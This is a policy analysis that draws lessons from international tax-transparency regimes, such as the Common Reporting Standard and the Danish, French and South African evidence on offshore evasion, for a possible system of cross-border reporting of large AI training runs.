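# Lessons from cross-border tax transparency for international reporting of AI training runs

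## Hidden offshore money and unreported training runs

Cross-border tax transparency is a group of international agreements that give tax authorities information about money, companies and profits outside their own territory. Most of them took shape after 2010. Before then, a person could put savings in a foreign bank and reasonably expect the tax office at home never to find out. Similarly, a company can now train a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model in a data centre abroad, and other governments may learn of it only when the company releases the model, if at all. Researchers have proposed that developers report their largest training runs and that governments share the reports. States have tried something similar with bank accounts for about ten years.

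### Why tax authorities could not see accounts abroad

Countries typically tax their residents on worldwide income. A French resident who earns interest in Zurich owes French tax on it, just as on interest earned in Lyon. Holding the Swiss account is legal, but leaving the income off the tax return is an offence. Domestic banks send the tax office their own figures, so it does not have to trust the taxpayer. Tax specialists call this third-party reporting, meaning that someone other than the party under scrutiny supplies the facts. Economists have found, including through an audit experiment in Denmark, that evasion tends to be widespread where such reporting is missing.

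Until 2017, most offshore banks told foreign tax authorities nothing unless an authority asked about a specific taxpayer it already suspected, as Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023*. Such requests also met political obstacles at home, according to Parrinello (2026) in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*. The best ground for suspicion was often the offshore account itself, which the tax office could not see. Some countries required owners to declare foreign holdings themselves (the United States has a form for accounts above $10,000), but this revealed only the holdings that owners chose to declare.

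Nobody could count this money directly, so Faye and colleagues, most of them at the EU Tax Observatory, a research laboratory in Paris, estimate it with a method that Gabriel Zucman published in 2013. If a French resident owns American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians see the shares in Swiss custody and record a liability to the rest of the world. Swiss statisticians correctly record nothing, because the shares don't belong to anyone in Switzerland. French statisticians should record an asset, but they miss it because they survey French banks and companies. As a result, the world's recorded liabilities exceed its recorded assets. After corrections, that gap is the estimate of the securities that households hold offshore. Bank deposits, which the method puts at 18% of the total, are then added.

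The corrections matter because, for instance, Chinese and Gulf state funds keep some holdings out of the international survey for strategic reasons, and without an adjustment their money would be counted as private people's hidden savings. After the adjustments, Faye and colleagues put the total at about $13 trillion in 2023, around 10% of world GDP or 7% of household financial wealth. The ratio to GDP was about 2% in 1980, rose over the next two decades as countries lifted restrictions on moving capital, and has shown no clear trend since. Because the total is calculated by subtraction, it is affected by errors in any of the figures used. The breakdown by place is less reliable than the total, because outside Switzerland the method assumes that securities are held in the same places as bank deposits.

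The $13 trillion includes both declared and undeclared money, so it does not measure evasion. To estimate the undeclared part, researchers had to rely on leaked client files from the Swiss arm of the bank HSBC, the Panama Papers, official investigations, and amnesties in which evaders came forward. Drawing on such evidence, *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) reports that 90–95% of offshore financial wealth went undeclared around 2007–08. Offshore wealth was roughly a tenth of world GDP, so the undeclared holdings would have been worth about 9% of world GDP. Leaks and amnesties are not random samples, so the true share may have been lower, but it would have to be much lower for most offshore wealth to have been declared.

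Researchers matched the leaked HSBC files and amnesty results to Danish, Norwegian and Swedish tax records and found that the wealthiest 0.01% of households held about half of the offshore wealth. Poor countries are exposed too. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that residents of low-income countries kept 11% of their financial wealth offshore in 2023, against about 7% for residents of high- and upper-middle-income countries.

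A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts foreign money or activity by offering secrecy, low tax or weak rules. Swiss bankers built the first large business of this kind from the 1920s, and just before the financial crisis of 2008–09 they still managed almost half of the world's offshore wealth. By 2023 Switzerland's share had fallen to 22%, while Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had each reached about 20% and the United States 10%. Large economies therefore take in a good deal of this money, as well as small islands. Some clients come to escape tax, but others want investment services that they cannot get at home or are hiding assets from a spouse, a creditor or a sanctions office. Clients with something to hide typically place a shell company or a trust between themselves and the account.

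### Evasion, avoidance and three regimes

Tax evasion is illegal. A person who doesn't declare income from a foreign account is evading tax. Tax avoidance reduces tax legally, for example when a wealthy person moves to a country with a special tax regime for rich newcomers. Alstadsæter and colleagues describe a grey zone between the two, which includes shifting corporate profits to shell companies.

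Evasion and avoidance need different remedies. A tax authority fighting evasion mainly needs information, because the tax is already due. With avoidance, it may know all the facts and still have no claim to tax, in which case only a change in the rules will help. Of the three regimes governments have built, two provide information and the third changes the rules.

The first is automatic exchange, in which governments send each other a fixed set of data every year without being asked. Its main instrument is the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up in 2014. Banks and other financial institutions identify non-residents' accounts and report the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the country where the account holder lives. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange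 of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) reports that 116 jurisdictions participate and that in 2024 they exchanged data on 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion. The United States does not take part but has its own 2010 law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign institutions to report accounts held by Americans.

Account data are of limited use when the account is in a company's name. The second regime therefore uses registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, account or asset. Parrinello, citing a count by Open Ownership, reports that 57 countries had a central register in 2024 and that close to 60% of them allowed some public access. Tax offices share these registers with the police and with investigators of money laundering and corruption.

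The third regime, the global minimum tax, applies to large multinational companies. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that these companies shifted $1 trillion of profits to havens in 2022, 35% of the profits they booked outside their home countries. Much of this was lawful or nearly so, so better information alone would not have stopped it. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories endorsed a minimum rate of 15%. If a company pays less than that in a country, a top-up tax makes up the difference. If that country does not collect the top-up, backstop rules let other countries collect it.

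### What a training run is and why governments want to know of it

Modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. The developer feeds the model text, images or other material, and software repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from the target and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and how often the run reuses the data.

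Training the most capable models takes an enormous amount of computation. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that a large run often needs thousands of specialised chips, wired together in one data centre and drawing a great deal of electricity. Chips are easier to track than data, algorithms or finished models because they are physical objects that can't easily be copied, and because a few firms dominate several steps of their production. This makes hardware the natural place to look for evidence of what AI developers are doing.

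Governments have several reasons to want to know about training runs. General performance improves fairly predictably as developers apply more compute, so the size of a run is an early, rough sign of what the model will be able to do. Governments' concerns include misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control over the model. The UN brief adds that rival states have more reason to race when neither can check the other's claims about its AI work. Timing also matters, because a run comes before a release, sometimes long before, and some of the risk arises inside the company during training and internal use.

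Compute is still an imperfect guide to risk. Sastry and colleagues point out that specialised systems, including some with military uses, can pose major risks with far less computing power than a frontier model needs. Reports based on the size of a training run would miss these systems, much as bank reports miss wealth held in houses or paintings.

The parties to a training run can be in different countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A developer based in one country can rent those chips in a data centre in a second, from a cloud company based in a third, and sell the model almost anywhere. The UN brief mentions such rentals as a way around checks based on where hardware is located or was shipped. A government whose citizens use the model, or whose networks are attacked with it, may have had no legal connection to the place where the model was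 trained.

### The problem the two fields share

In both fields, the party with the information has a reason to withhold it, and the government that wants it cannot compel disclosure. A Swiss banker who reported clients to French tax authorities risked losing those clients, and French officials could not order the banker to report them. Alstadsæter and colleagues observe that even under automatic exchange, some institutions may fall short because they fear losing customers and foreign tax authorities pose no real threat to them. AI developers have trade secrets to protect, and Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of monitoring compute. According to the UN brief, states that see verification as a threat to their security or as meddling in domestic affairs are likely to resist it. A regulator in one country also cannot order a data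 centre in another to open its records.

The parallel with tax is an inference. The UN brief draws its comparison with banks' duty to verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering, which it mentions alongside airlines' duty to check passenger lists. Tax evasion also differs from unreported training runs in a way that affects the whole comparison. Tax evaders hide money to avoid a tax bill, but a developer may have good reasons to keep a training run secret even if it has broken no rule, and its own government may also prefer secrecy.

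### What governments tell each other now

No international exchange of training-run reports was publicly known as of early December 2026. Governments' public discussions of information sharing have been about incidents and test results.

The broadest recent text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. Nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format. On serious incidents, they only recognised the value of timely sharing and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not require signatories to tell another government that a training run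 has begun, how large it is or where it takes place. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

Washington and Beijing have discussed a narrower arrangement, which would cover AI incidents that could affect national security. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for such incidents (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). By mid-November, public statements had still not specified who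 would staff the notification channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

An incident alert would come only after something had gone wrong, so it would leave out every training run that had caused no trouble yet. In that respect it is closer to the old exchange of tax information on request, which also began only when there was cause for alarm, than to the yearly files that tax authorities now send each other. The UN brief also describes a fuller arrangement, which it presents as an idea under discussion among computer scientists. Developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing power would verify the notice before granting access.

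### Four questions for a reporting regime

An international reporting system for training runs would first need a definition of what to count. Tax officials count balances and income in currency, and they argue over which assets to include. For training runs, the obvious measure is FLOP, with a threshold above which developers must declare a run. Developers could escape this requirement in two ways familiar from tax. Leaving a run above the threshold undeclared is the counterpart of tax evasion. Rearranging the work so that it falls just outside the definition is closer to tax avoidance, which better detection will not prevent.

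Automatic exchange of tax information relies on reports from banks, which hold the records and, in principle, have less to gain from lying than their customers do. In AI, the developer knows the most about a training run and also has the most to protect. The data centre's owner is the closest equivalent to a bank, unless the developer owns the data centre.

Somebody also has to check the reports. A tax office can compare the bank's figures with the taxpayer's return. Under the CRS, the Global Forum, which has more than 170 member jurisdictions, reviews whether countries make their banks comply. A report on a training run is of little use without a second record to compare it with, such as chip sales, electricity use or a cloud company's bills, and someone with the right to check.

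Tax havens had little reason to give up secrecy until other countries penalised it or rewarded cooperation, because a haven earns fees from the money it shelters while other countries lose the tax. The CRS relies partly on reciprocity, since a country must be able to collect and send data before it receives any. This gives governments that want data a motive to join, but it also shuts out poor countries that cannot run the system, and it has not brought in the United States, the world's largest financial centre. A state that hosts large data centres could be in much the same position as a haven, because it would gain investment and tax revenue while other countries bore some of the risk.

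## Automatic exchange of bank account data and its effect on evasion

Under the Common Reporting Standard, financial institutions report deposits, shares, bonds, fund holdings and certain insurance products. Economists have combined these reports with tax returns, audits and records of bank transfers to estimate how much evasion the system has stopped. The estimates are mostly large, but they depend a good deal on how the sending and receiving governments applied the standard.

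### One account, from bank to tax return

Suppose a resident of Denmark keeps shares and cash at a bank in Zurich. The bank must first establish the customer's tax residence. A new customer signs a declaration of tax residence and gives a taxpayer number, and the bank checks the declaration against the identity documents it holds. For accounts opened before the rules took effect, the bank searches its files for signs of residence abroad, such as a Danish address or telephone number. If the account is in the name of a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also identify the people who control the company.

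After the end of the year, the bank sends the Swiss tax authority a standard record of the customer's details, balance and income, and the authority forwards it to Denmark. Participating countries exchange their files each September in a common computer format, so the Danish tax office receives the data about nine months after the year ends. Switzerland sent its first files in 2018, for the tax year 2017.

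Denmark receives about 650,000 of these records a year, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had access to all the records for 2016–2019. The Danish tax authority tries to match each record to a taxpayer by number, name, date of birth and address, and the researchers accepted only matches that scored above 99% on the authority's scale. In 2019, 68% of the records on individuals met that threshold. The authority could not match any of the records from about a quarter of the foreign banks, nearly all of them small. Other countries also have difficulty matching records. *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026) cites an average match rate of around 80% across the countries that receive CRS data.

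Once the tax office has linked a record to a person, it can compare the income in the record with the income on the tax return. Danish returns arrive largely filled in with figures from domestic employers and banks, but the office does not enter the foreign data, so taxpayers must add foreign income themselves. From 2018, the office wrote to some account holders that it knew about their foreign accounts. In June of that year, 8% of the people who had received a letter corrected their 2016 return, compared with less than 1% of other account holders. The office did not choose the recipients at random, so the letters may not explain the whole difference.

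### Exchange on request

Before automatic exchange, a Danish official could ask about an account in Zurich only with grounds to suspect its owner. In 2009 the G20 governments pressed each tax haven to sign at least twelve bilateral agreements allowing such requests. The agreements had little lasting effect. *Tackling tax evasion*, in *Economic Policy*, summarizes research by Agustín Bénétrix, Lorenz Emter and Martin Schmitz showing that some depositors moved their money to the havens with the fewest treaties, and that the initial fall in deposits elsewhere wore off.

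Exchange on request still exists and seems to work for its narrower purpose. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency and effective exchange* (2026) counts more than 18,000 requests to 39 monitored jurisdictions in 2023–2024, with 84% answered within six months. Officials who already have a reason to look into a taxpayer can request details such as old bank statements, but requests could never supply such reasons on the scale that automatic exchange does. In 2024 governments made requests about at least 32,000 taxpayers, while automatic exchange covered millions of accounts (OECD, 2025).

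### Why reports from banks reduce evasion

In the standard economic model of tax evasion, a taxpayer weighs the tax saved by hiding income against the chance of detection and the penalty. Suppose someone owes €100 in tax on hidden income and would have to pay €160 if caught, which is the tax plus a 60% penalty. Hiding the income saves money on average whenever the probability of detection is below 62.5%. If a tax office audits only a few returns in a hundred, the probability is far below that. If the office already has the bank's record, it can find the missing income by comparing the record with the tax return, and the probability may approach 100%.

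The best-known evidence comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011), which reports a field experiment run with the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The evasion rate was 0.23% for income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, and around 40% for self-employment income, which people report themselves. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, but hardly by enough to explain a gap this large. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

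It was far from certain that foreign banks would report as accurately as domestic ones. Danish banks report accurately in part because the Danish authorities can audit and fine them. Those authorities can't easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's authorities collect no extra tax when a local bank reports a Danish customer correctly.

### Deposits in havens

Most early studies of the CRS used data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. Banks in each reporting country disclose how much residents of every other country have on deposit with them, so researchers can see, for example, the total that Germans keep in Swiss banks. The studies usually compare the change in haven deposits after the CRS took effect with the change in similar deposits that it should not have affected, such as those in countries that are not havens. The difference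 is the estimated effect.

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated that haven deposits fell by 11.5%. Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019), in *Hidden treasures*, estimated a fall of 25%. Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Information*, followed deposits from 2014 to 2018, separated out the effect of earlier European Union rules on savings, and found a fall of 26%.

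The estimates differ partly because researchers counted different groups' deposits. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz used unpublished BIS figures that separate households from companies and investment funds. When countries joined the system, household deposits in havens fell by 28.5%, but deposits of all customers other than banks fell by only 12.5%, because households had held about 35% of that larger total. If household deposits fell by the same share in all the havens that report to the BIS, households withdrew about $119 billion out of $416 billion. Depositors began withdrawing money before the first data exchange and, unlike after the 2009 agreements, did not bring it back.

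These falls do not measure evasion. Faye and colleagues estimate that deposits make up less than a fifth of offshore wealth. The BIS totals also mix declared and undeclared money. A depositor who closes a Swiss account may bring the money home and pay tax on it, but may instead buy a flat in London or open an account in a country outside the system. Someone who keeps the account and starts declaring it has stopped evading tax without moving any money. Parrinello points out that offshore wealth could therefore stay at about the same level while the hidden part of it shrank. Researchers need people's tax records to see whether they pay the tax they owe.

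### The Danish tax gap

Boas and colleagues obtained such records for the whole Danish population to estimate how much of the offshore tax gap (the unpaid tax Danes owed on foreign wealth) automatic exchange had closed. They looked for three kinds of change, using a different method for each.

Some owners of haven accounts brought their money home. Danish banks report transfers from abroad to the tax authority, and the researchers could distinguish transfers from people's own haven accounts from payments out of other people's haven accounts, such as fees or wages. The two kinds of transfer moved together from 2005 to 2012. In 2013, when governments announced the new standard, transfers from people's own accounts began to rise relative to the others, eventually by 150%. Transfers from non-haven countries showed no such divergence. Almost all of the increase came from the wealthiest 1% of taxpayers,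 and more than half from the wealthiest 0.1%.

If the owners had already declared this money, their declared foreign wealth should have fallen when they moved it. It did not fall, but their wealth in Denmark rose by the full amount of the transfers. After three years, every 100 kroner brought home yielded about 2.2 kroner in extra income tax a year. Danes repatriated an estimated 13.2 billion kroner (roughly $2 billion) from 2013 to 2019. An amnesty that ended in 2013 does not explain this, because only 192 people used it and leaving them out hardly changes the result.

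Other owners left the money abroad and began to declare it. About 15,000 Danes declared foreign financial income in 2015 and almost 50,000 in 2020. People started declaring in the first year covered by reports from the country where they had their account, which was 2016 for some countries and 2017 for others. This timing makes other explanations unlikely. Most of these accounts were small and outside tax havens. Boas and colleagues attribute about 6 billion kroner of newly declared wealth to the CRS. They assume no effect on people with more than 100,000 kroner of foreign income, whose declarations had been rising since 2006 with no visible break when reporting began.

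A third group still declared too little, but the bank reports now exposed them. Their undeclared wealth was an estimated 3.6 billion kroner, based on random audits.

Boas and colleagues then estimated how much wealth would have stayed hidden without the CRS. They added up the accounts that banks had reported, an allowance for accounts the banks had missed, and the money that owners had brought home, for a total of about 77.5 billion kroner. Subtracting the roughly 47 billion that owners would have declared anyway left 30.1 billion kroner.

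| What had become of the wealth by about 2019 | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners had brought it to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners had left it abroad and begun to declare it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Owners had not declared it, but audits based on bank reports could find it | 3.6 | 12% |
| It was still out of the tax authority's reach | 7.3 | 24% |

Automatic exchange is usually said to have closed about 70% of the gap. The figure is 67% if only wealth on which the authority had secured the tax is counted, because officials had so far corrected only part of the third group. Statistical uncertainty in the three responses gives a range of 56% to 95%. The denominator, the size of the gap, adds more uncertainty because it is the difference between two much larger estimates, and an error of 5 billion kroner in either would change it by a sixth. An independent calculation based on global investment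 statistics from before the CRS supports the estimate of the gap, giving 27.2 billion kroner.

These figures cover only accounts that people hold in their own names. Danes hold almost as much offshore wealth through companies, for which the evidence is thinner but consistent with these figures. Transfers from haven accounts whose owner of record, typically a shell company, was in a different haven rose about 500% relative to the comparison group between 2012 and 2019.

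Boas and colleagues calculate that the system's extra revenue for Denmark would be 7.7 times the combined costs of the tax authority and the banks, even if compliance had not improved on wealth held through companies.

### Why evasion on reported income did not disappear

In 2019 foreign banks reported 540 million kroner of interest and dividends earned by Danes, and the recipients left at least 87 million of it off their tax returns. That is an evasion rate of 16%, against 0.23% for income reported by third parties in the earlier Danish experiment. Foreign reports are much better than none, but far less effective than domestic ones.

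Audits help explain the difference. Boas and colleagues identified 3,655 taxpayers whose foreign banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more income than the taxpayers had declared. Auditors completed 543 cases, including 99 of the 100 with the largest gaps. Scaling up from these cases, the researchers estimated that 78% of the whole group had underreported their income. The share was only about 45% among the 100 largest gaps, where the discrepancy was often the result of a mistake.

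Only about half of the apparent shortfall was real. Banks made most of the mistakes, wrongly reporting about 43 million kroner of income. For 40% of this sum the amount or currency was wrong, for 22% the taxpayer had no foreign income, and for 14% the customer did not live in Denmark. Taxpayers had reported another 15 million kroner in the wrong place, either on a spouse's return or under another heading.

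Even a correct report can be hard to turn into a tax bill. A Dane may own shares in a Dutch company through a bank in Luxembourg. The Netherlands may already have taxed the dividend, and Denmark has to allow for that. Of the dividends that foreign banks reported, 81% arose in a country other than the one that sent the record. The Danish tax office therefore has to examine each discrepancy before charging tax, and it does not have the staff to examine them all. Some taxpayers may have noticed that many cases go unexamined. Others may not have known in 2019 that the office had the data, so the rate of underreporting could since have fallen.

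Few developers do very large training runs, so a regulator could probably read every report on them. The tax office's shortage of auditors may therefore matter less for AI. Wrong or unusable reports are more likely to be a problem for AI too, because that problem arises wherever one government depends on companies that answer to another government. Both points are inferences from the Danish results.

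### Governments at both ends

All participating countries use the same standard, the CRS, but some havens prepared their banks for it much more thoroughly than others. Alstadsæter and colleagues measured the effect of this difference using records of transfers from 41 havens to company accounts in Norway. They studied haven accounts whose direct owner was in a second haven, such as a Swiss account in the name of a Cayman Islands company. The CRS exposes the people behind these accounts by requiring the bank to identify them. For comparison, the researchers used accounts whose owner was in the same haven as the bank. These mostly serve ordinary trade, and the CRS generally doesn't affect them.

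After the CRS took effect, the value of transfers from the exposed accounts rose by about 63% relative to the comparison group. The researchers then used the OECD's peer reviews to divide the havens by how much effort they had made to inform and train their financial institutions. Transfers rose by 73% where the effort was substantial and showed no statistically significant change where there was little or none. The quality of the haven's written law made less difference. Alstadsæter and colleagues describe the difference in effort as one of enforcement, but they measured outreach. Inspections and fines generally came later, after banks had filed their first reports.

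The contrast is less sharp than the two headline figures suggest. Given the standard errors, the 73% rise could be anywhere from about 6% to 180%, and transfers from the less active havens, which were few to begin with, could have risen by up to a third. Havens that made an effort also tended to be richer and have larger banking sectors. The result holds when the researchers exclude the richest havens or the large financial centres, but they do not claim that outreach caused the difference. They also could not see whether the owners had previously hidden the money.

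To study the countries receiving the data, they used BIS deposit data again and asked which features of a country's tax administration went with a larger fall in its residents' haven deposits. They had dozens of features to consider, from the age of the staff to the share of the budget spent on salaries, but data for only 29 countries. With that imbalance, a researcher can find a model to support almost any conclusion, so they tested many combinations of features by computer and gave more weight to those that fitted the data best. Signs of digitisation, such as spending on information technology and the share of people who file income tax returns electronically, were more consistently linked to larger falls in deposits than the number of staff was.

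In Alstadsæter and colleagues' main regression, haven deposits fell by 34% where electronic filing was above the median and by about 23% elsewhere. The fall was therefore roughly one and a half times as large with more electronic filing, although the effect of digitisation is often described as a doubling, including by Alstadsæter and colleagues themselves. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and electronic filing may also reflect other things, including how much a government wants to catch evaders. It is still plausible that digitisation strengthens the effect, since taxpayers and their advisers have little reason to fear data that the tax office can't process.

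If the same holds for AI, a government that joins an exchange of training-run reports would need not only to pass a law but also to explain the rules to data-centre operators and employ people who can interpret what other governments send. No government has tried this, so the tax results are only a guide.

### Denmark compared with France and South Africa

The Danish results may apply widely. The banks that report on Danes also report on residents of more than 100 other countries, in the same format and under the same rules, and the Danish tax office did not use the data especially aggressively. But the office is well funded, had long experience of third-party reporting, and held unusually complete records of its residents' wealth to check the reports against. Danes also keep relatively little money offshore. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of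 Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less.

French taxpayers responded similarly, but by a different route. In *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital*, Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 150,000 French taxpayers declared a foreign account before automatic exchange was announced, and nearly 400,000 a year after the first data arrived. The entire rise in declared foreign income came from people who had declared no foreign account up to 2013.

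Many of them came forward through a French disclosure programme that ran from 2013 to 2017 and offered lower penalties and, in practice, freedom from prosecution. The government openly presented it as a chance to come forward before the banks began to report. About 45,000 households declared some €32 billion of assets. An earlier programme, launched in 2009 when evaders had much less to fear, had brought in about €7 billion. The difference suggests that the threat of bank reports encouraged disclosure, but other things had changed too. From 2013, French courts convicted several people on the basis of leaked HSBC files, and some of the cases received wide publicity. Participants seem to have been honest, since what they declared closely matches what their banks later reported.

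South Africa is a harder test. Its residents hold more than a million foreign accounts worth over $80 billion, about 20% of the country's GDP. Johannesen and colleagues found that declared foreign financial income was fairly stable from 2010 to 2015, roughly doubled in 2016–2017 as the first exchanges began, and stayed there until at least 2020. Even then, foreign banks reported about twice as much income as taxpayers declared, so the researchers conclude that around half of South Africans' foreign financial income remained undeclared. They assume that the banks' figures are right, however, and the Danish auditors found that only about half of such a gap was real, so the true share could be much lower.

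South Africans who did not declare their foreign income faced little risk of being caught. Leaving it off the return raised the chance of a correction after an audit by about one percentage point for the average taxpayer with foreign income, and by nearly five points for the largest amounts. Declaring foreign income made an audit more likely, probably because the tax office gave complicated returns higher risk scores. The office had the bank reports but was evidently not using them systematically to decide whom to audit.

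South African taxpayers responded much as the standard model predicts. The number who declared more than $100,000 of foreign income almost tripled, while the number who declared less barely changed. In Denmark the increase came mainly from small accounts, perhaps because many of the wealthiest owners had already brought their money home. The South African results suggest that a tax office with few auditors can still gain from automatic exchange if it concentrates on the largest accounts. They also make it unlikely that the Danish figure of 70% holds everywhere.

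### What the OECD's totals include

The OECD's latest annual totals, for 2024, are 171 million accounts and almost €13 trillion. An early OECD count from 2019, which Alstadsæter and colleagues cite, gave 47 million accounts and about €4.9 trillion. Much of the growth reflects new participants and fuller reporting, so it does not show that people moved more money abroad. More recently, the number of accounts has risen much faster than the value of the assets, which suggests that most of the added accounts are small.

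The OECD's €13 trillion and the $13 trillion that Faye and colleagues estimate for offshore wealth measure different things. The OECD's total includes accounts in countries that are not havens, such as those held by people who have moved abroad for work, and accounts that belong to trading companies. In Parrinello's summary of data from 16 countries, havens held 60% of the reported wealth, and the average account contained about $70,000.

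The OECD also reports that governments have identified at least €135 billion in additional revenue (tax, interest and penalties) through exchange of information and related measures, including about €48 billion in developing countries. This total covers exchange on request, voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore tax investigations as well as automatic exchange. It also goes back to 2009, eight years before the first exchange under the CRS (OECD, *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*, 2026).

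The €135 billion total does not show how much would have come in without the CRS. The French programme alone immediately raised about €7.8 billion, and its participants were responding to both the coming bank reports and the prosecutions. The total may also omit some of the benefit. When a Dane moves hidden money to a bank in Copenhagen, the tax on later interest is collected as ordinary domestic revenue, and a tax office has no obvious way to attribute it to an agreement with Switzerland. Boas and colleagues estimate this extra revenue at 294 million kroner a year, or almost $50 million, for Denmark alone.

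## How account holders and havens escaped reporting

In the Danish study, almost a quarter of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden was still out of the tax authority's reach in about 2019. Banks that failed to report probably account for some of this, but the CRS also has limits. It binds only the countries that have joined, applies only to financial assets and lets certain companies withhold their owners' names. The OECD published the standard in July 2014 and the first countries began collecting data in January 2016, so account holders and their advisers had almost eighteen months to look for ways round it.

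### Countries outside the agreement

The European Union's Savings Directive, an early form of automatic exchange, took effect in 2005, long before the CRS. Switzerland and several other countries signed related agreements. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) point out in *Automatic for the (tax) people* that the directive covered only interest income and a limited group of countries. A German saver could escape it by exchanging bonds for shares, or by moving the account to a haven that had not signed an agreement.

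Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that the bilateral treaties of 2009 also led account holders to move some deposits to the havens with the fewest treaties. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) reviewed the research on these earlier agreements in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*. The studies all concluded that the agreements had relocated hidden wealth without reducing evasion overall.

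Most of the well-known havens joined the CRS, which left account holders far fewer places to escape reporting. Bénétrix and colleagues still found signs that households shifted deposits to the havens that had stayed out.

The United States also stayed out of the CRS and was the most obvious destination. It had less need of the CRS than other countries did, because it already obtained data on Americans' accounts under FATCA, by threatening foreign banks with a tax on their American income. Its FATCA agreements provide for some data in return, but the United States has not accepted the CRS duty to identify the people behind passive companies and report them to their home countries.

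Casi and colleagues compared foreigners' deposits in the United States with those in other non-haven countries, mostly EU or OECD members, from the end of 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. After the first CRS countries began collecting data, deposits in the United States rose by about 9% relative to deposits in the other countries. Over the same period, deposits in five havens (Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Hong Kong and Macau) fell by 14% (11.5% in the published version).

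The researchers call the American result preliminary. Because the United States is the only country on one side of the comparison, the result can't be separated from the effects of anything else that drew foreign deposits there in 2016 and 2017, such as rising interest rates. It is also unclear from the data whether the depositors were evading tax. Faye and colleagues find that the American share of the world's offshore wealth has grown since 2001, but so have the shares of the United Kingdom and the Asian financial centres, which take part in the CRS.

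An agreement on AI training runs would have a similar gap if a country with many large data centres stayed out. This is an inference from tax reporting, and developers cannot move training runs abroad as easily as savers can move bank balances.

### Property instead of securities

The CRS leaves out houses and land. British land records list the company that owns a flat in London, but nobody reported the flat each year to the tax office in the owner's home country. According to *The End of Londongrad* (2025), property deals also rarely receive the scrutiny that financial transactions do, and an offshore shell company is often enough to hide the buyer's name.

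In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) studied official records of British property purchases by foreign companies and found that purchases rose significantly among companies registered in the havens that the CRS affected most. They estimate the additional investment at £16–19 billion between 2013 and 2016, before any country had sent its first file. In a later version, *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (2025), they conclude that offshore investors replaced financial assets with property and that property makes up a growing share of their portfolios.

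How much of the money went into property is less certain. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British property. The 2022 version of the study gave 24–27%, but that was an extrapolation to property in all countries, so the two percentages measure different things. The sums also differ, since the 2022 version's £16–19 billion was worth less than $30 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The evidence that money moved into property is good, but the amount could be well above or below the usual figure.

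### Accounts in a company's name

Under the CRS, a bank must identify the people behind a company only if the company is a passive entity, meaning one that mainly holds money. An active entity is one that trades, which generally means that less than half of its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, and less than half of its assets produce such income. The bank reports an active entity only to the country where the company is resident, and does not report its owners. The reason for the exemption is that a real business has staff and premises, which are harder to move than a portfolio of shares.

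Suppose a British resident owns a consultancy registered in the Isle of Man, and the consultancy has an account at a bank on the island. Because the consultancy is local, the bank does not report the account, and the British tax office never learns of it.

Customers declare which class their company belongs to, and bank staff check the declaration against what they know of the business. Parrinello points out that even a bank with doubts has an incentive to accept the declaration, because a company classed as active means less work for the bank, and the bank may lose the customer by asking awkward questions.

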